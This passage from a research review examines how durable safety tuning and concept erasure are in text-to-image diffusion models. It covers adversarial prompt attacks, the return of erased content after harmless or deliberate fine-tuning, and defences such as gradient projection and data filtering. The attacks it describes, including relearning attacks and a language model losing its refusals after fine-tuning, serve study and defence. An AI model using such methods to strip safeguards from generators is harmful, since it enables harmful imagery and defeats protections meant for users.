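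How much this proves depends on which model the attacks targeted. Researchers can search for adversarial prompts on the original generator and reuse them on the tuned one, or search on the tuned model itself. Reusing prompts tests only whether the tuned model resists wordings that worked on the original. A search on the tuned model looks for that model's own weak points, as a determined attacker would.

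Liu and colleagues do not say whether they searched for attack prompts on AlignGuard or on another model. A successful search on AlignGuard should have pushed its unsafe rate well above 0.07, but three of the four attacks barely changed it. Either the tuning is very robust or the prompts came from a search on another model. SneakyPrompt may be an exception, because *SafeText* (2025), a paper on tuning the text encoder, notes that this method tailors its prompts to each model, tuned or not. If Liu and colleagues ran it in the usual way, the 0.09 unsafe rate comes from an attack aimed at AlignGuard.

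Ruan and colleagues do not name the target of their attacks on SC-DPO either. Both studies attacked ESD-u on the same generator with SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion, but Liu and colleagues found rates of 21% and 22%, while Ruan and colleagues found 9.0% and 33.8%. The starting prompts, the training of ESD-u or the target of the search must have differed, so comparing the two studies doesn't show whether AlignGuard or SC-DPO is harder to attack. Within each study, AlignGuard beats ESD-u by 12 to 14 points on these two attacks, and SC-DPO beats it by about 3.5 points.

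Attacks aimed at a particular model succeed more often than its results on ordinary test prompts suggest. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports that models with an erased concept can look safe on ordinary inappropriate prompts but fail when the wording of those prompts changes slightly. Among preference-tuned systems, DUO has the clearest test of this kind, because Park and colleagues used each tuned model's own weights to attack it.

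The choice of judge also affects measured safety under attack. On a set of Ring-A-Bell prompts, Peng and colleagues again got conflicting results for UCE. Q16 flagged 80% of UCE's images and 76% of the untuned model's, while their vote among vision-language models flagged 24% and 56%. For Safe Latent Diffusion, Q16 flagged fewer images than the vote did, 12% compared with 32%. Liu and colleagues relied on Q16 and NudeNet, so the rates in the Ring-A-Bell row above might have been quite different with another judge.

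An unsafe rate is also an average over single images, so a low rate protects ordinary users from unwanted pictures much better than it stops an attacker who generates many. Suppose 7% of images are truly harmful and each is an independent draw. Ten images give a 52% chance of at least one harmful picture, and 50 images give 97%. AlignGuard's true rate is probably lower than 7% because the classifiers raise false alarms, but even at 1%, 50 images give a 39% chance.

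### Harmless fine-tuning

People who download an open image model often train it further, such as to draw a product or imitate a style. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested how such training affects concept erasure. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned each model on other, randomly chosen concepts from the same domain. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained on pictures of other celebrities.

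Each cell in the table gives the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images that showed the erased content before and after the extra training. In the last column, the erased content is self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, as detected by Q16. That column includes only images from I2P prompts labelled at least 70% likely to produce an inappropriate image.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
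|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.14 → 0.95 | 0.19 → 0.99 | 0.55 → 0.84 |
| EraseDiff | 0.00 → 0.69 | 0.00 → 1.00 | 0.32 → 0.88 |
| SHS | 0.08 → 0.89 | 0.40 → 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.85 |
| SalUn | 0.36 → 0.94 | 0.83 → 0.91 | 0.84 → 0.87 |
| SDD | 0.56 → 0.97 | 0.00 → 0.36 | – |
| MACE | 0.04 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.03 | 0.28 → 0.32 |
| UCE | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.02 → 0.03 | 0.65 → 0.67 |

ESD, EraseDiff and SHS lost most of their effect on unsafe content. UCE hardly changed, but it had removed little unsafe content to begin with. MACE, which combines UCE-style edits to the cross-attention layers with some further training, is the only method that both suppressed unsafe content and kept it suppressed. Its increase of 0.04 is within the margin of error. (The dash for SDD marks a model that erasure had left unable to draw anything usable.)

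Further training sometimes brought back erased content that the prompt hadn't asked for. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased cars from a model, and after further training it drew a car when prompted for an airplane. They found this with ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD on at least one of their object tests. If violent or sexual content returned the same way, a person with a harmless request could receive a harmful picture.

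#### Why suppressed content comes back

Fine-tuning on new images uses the ordinary noise-prediction loss, which has no term that protects the earlier safety tuning. The original weights were fitted to data that included harmless images, and safety tuning moved the model away from those weights, so training on harmless images will often move it part of the way back. Consistent with this explanation, *SPQR* reports that harmless fine-tuning made models less safe while improving their general ability.

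Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified linear model to find out what determines how strongly the erased content returns. One factor is the overlap between the directions in which training on the new images moves the weights and the directions that erasure changed. Any overlap above zero brings back some of the content. The other factor is curvature, or how steeply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. If the loss along one direction is quadratic, with slope $g$ at the current weights and curvature $h$, training to the minimum moves the weights by $g/h$. A slope of 0.01 moves them by 0.01 when the curvature is 1, and by 0.5 when it is 0.02. Even a small slope can therefore undo a large change if the curvature in that direction is low.

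*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) measured how many training images it takes to restore an erased concept. Fifty images were enough to restore golf balls after ESD-u had erased them, and ESD-x was about four times as robust. The proposed explanation is that ESD-u changes the layers outside cross-attention, which ordinary fine-tuning also updates. Restoring an artistic style took more images than restoring an object, apparently because the model stores a style across many more weights.

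This explanation matters for DUO because it freezes the cross-attention layers and changes the layers that ordinary fine-tuning updates. This design protects DUO against adversarial prompts but may leave it more exposed to further training, although Park and colleagues did not test this in their attacks.

#### Erasure results and preference tuning

The image studies cited here that published figures tested only erasure methods. *SPQR*'s examples of lost safety also come from erasure methods (ESD, AdvUnlearn, STEREO and RECE). There are two reasons to expect preference-tuned generators to lose safety too. Diffusion-DPO keeps the tuned model close to the original, and a small change may be easy to reverse. Suriyakumar and colleagues also report that the number of concepts removed at once is one of two main influences on how strongly they return, and AlignGuard covers 723 concepts.

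However, UCE's edits survived harmless training on celebrities and objects, so the size of the change may matter less than its location. Researchers could run a direct test with little compute by fine-tuning the published AlignGuard model on harmless pictures and measuring its unsafe rate again.

The closest evidence about preference tuning comes from language models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a Llama 3.1 model aligned with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The model complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test, but it complied with 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples and 67.9% after 5,000. The comparison with image generators is loose. A language model can refuse in its first few words, and a small change may remove that habit, whereas an image generator has to learn to draw something else. Still, the result shows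 that training on preference pairs does not by itself make safety last.

### Hidden or removed

Suppressed content can come back easily if the model's weights can still produce it and the tuning only stopped the usual prompts from triggering it. If the tuning removed that ability, the model would have to learn the content again from new examples. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two cases, because the model produces safe pictures in both.

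Fine-tuning on unrelated images can show whether erasure removed a concept or only hid it. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' celebrity test, some models again drew recognizable faces of people whose pictures were not in the new training data. Those models' weights must have kept information about the faces, which erasure had only hidden.

Training on the erased concept itself gives weaker evidence that the concept survived erasure, because the new images could have taught it to the model again. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that concepts erased by ESD and UCE returned in high quality after light fine-tuning, and concludes that both methods often change only surface behaviour. This seems to conflict with the UCE results in the table above, but the training there used unrelated concepts. UCE's edits may survive harmless updates but fail when someone trains the model to restore the concept.

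To interpret how many images it takes to bring a concept back, researchers need a control, a similar model never trained on the concept. If ESD-u's model relearns golf balls from 50 images and the control needs thousands, the erasure left most of the concept in the model. If both need about 50, the erasure was real and golf balls are easy to learn. The test works with harmless objects, so nobody needs to train a model on harmful pictures. Training the control takes the most compute. For a different purpose, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained one text-to-image design on datasets of 100,000 to 8 million images that differed only in the share of unsafe pictures, from 0% to 9.6%. Their models with no unsafe training images could serve as controls for safety tuning.

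If an attack finds an input that restores the content, the weights still hold it. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because a better search might find such an input. DUO's corrupted images under the attack on its weights suggest that the tuning changed more than the response to particular words, but they do not prove that the content is gone.

In theory, Diffusion-DPO suppresses behaviour without removing it, because its ideal solution never reduces an image's probability to zero. Real training can suppress images more than this solution does, especially at low penalty weights, so how much of the original ability remains has to be measured.

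### Deliberate retraining

Liu and colleagues argue that the safety change is hard to reverse once a developer merges the AlignGuard adapter into the original weights and publishes only the sum:

$$W'=W+\Delta W$$

The argument is sound against simple removal. Nobody can tell from a published weight of 0.75 alone whether the adapter added 0.05 to an original 0.70 or subtracted 0.05 from an original 0.80.

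The protection works only if $W$ stays private. The original weights of every model that Liu and colleagues tuned are already public, so merging would help only a developer who tunes a new model before its first release.

Liu and colleagues also limit the claim in their supplement, writing that the change is hard to revert "without re-training". Someone who wants the harmful content back can retrain the model, and they report no test of how much effort that takes. Retraining in the opposite direction would probably take no more than the 14 hours or so on one graphics card that AlignGuard's training took, and it could take much less if the safety training only hid the content. Merging is still worthwhile because it takes no extra work and stops casual users, but it gives little protection against someone with a graphics card and a set of images.

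#### Defences built for retraining

Some unlearning methods update a finished model by minimizing a specially designed loss. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces a relearning attack, DiMRA, that reverses leading methods of this kind. Diffusion-DPO also updates a finished model by minimizing a designed loss, so it may have the same weakness. As a defence, the paper proposes DiMUM (diffusion model unlearning by memorization). In the paper's tests, DiMUM was more robust to DiMRA than earlier methods and better at preserving the model's general ability. The attack and the defence come from the same paper, so other attacks might do better against DiMUM.

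The projected-gradient approach addresses the overlap that Suriyakumar and colleagues describe. In general, gradient projection removes the part of a weight update that lies along certain directions. For example, if the update is (0.3, 0.4) and harmless images mostly use the first direction, projection leaves (0, 0.4). Later training on harmless images should then rarely disturb the safety change, because it lies only along directions those images seldom use. Projection protects less against someone who trains on the unwanted concept itself, because those images would change the weights along the remaining directions.

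Other methods try to prepare a model for an attacker. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) aims to stop a model from relearning what it has unlearned, and *GIFT* (2025) aims to make a model resist malicious fine-tuning while preserving its safe concepts. Such defences are difficult because the owner of an open model should be able to teach it new harmless subjects but not harmful ones, and both kinds of training use the same procedure. A defence that blocked all further training would remove one of the main reasons for publishing the weights.

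#### Filtering before training

A developer training a new model can also leave out harmful images from the start, so that safety tuning has less to hide. *No Safe Dose*, by Friedrich and colleagues, tests how clean the data has to be, and its title implies that even a small share of unsafe images matters. This fits with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which still showed some of the old skew towards nudity after its developers had filtered the training images.

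Filtering the training data cannot stop someone from fine-tuning the model on harmful images later, but they should need more images, since the model would be learning the content for the first time. It is unclear how filtering and safety tuning work together in a commercial release. The durability results above come from academic erasure methods, mostly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and none of them covers safety tuning that a company applied before publishing its own weights.
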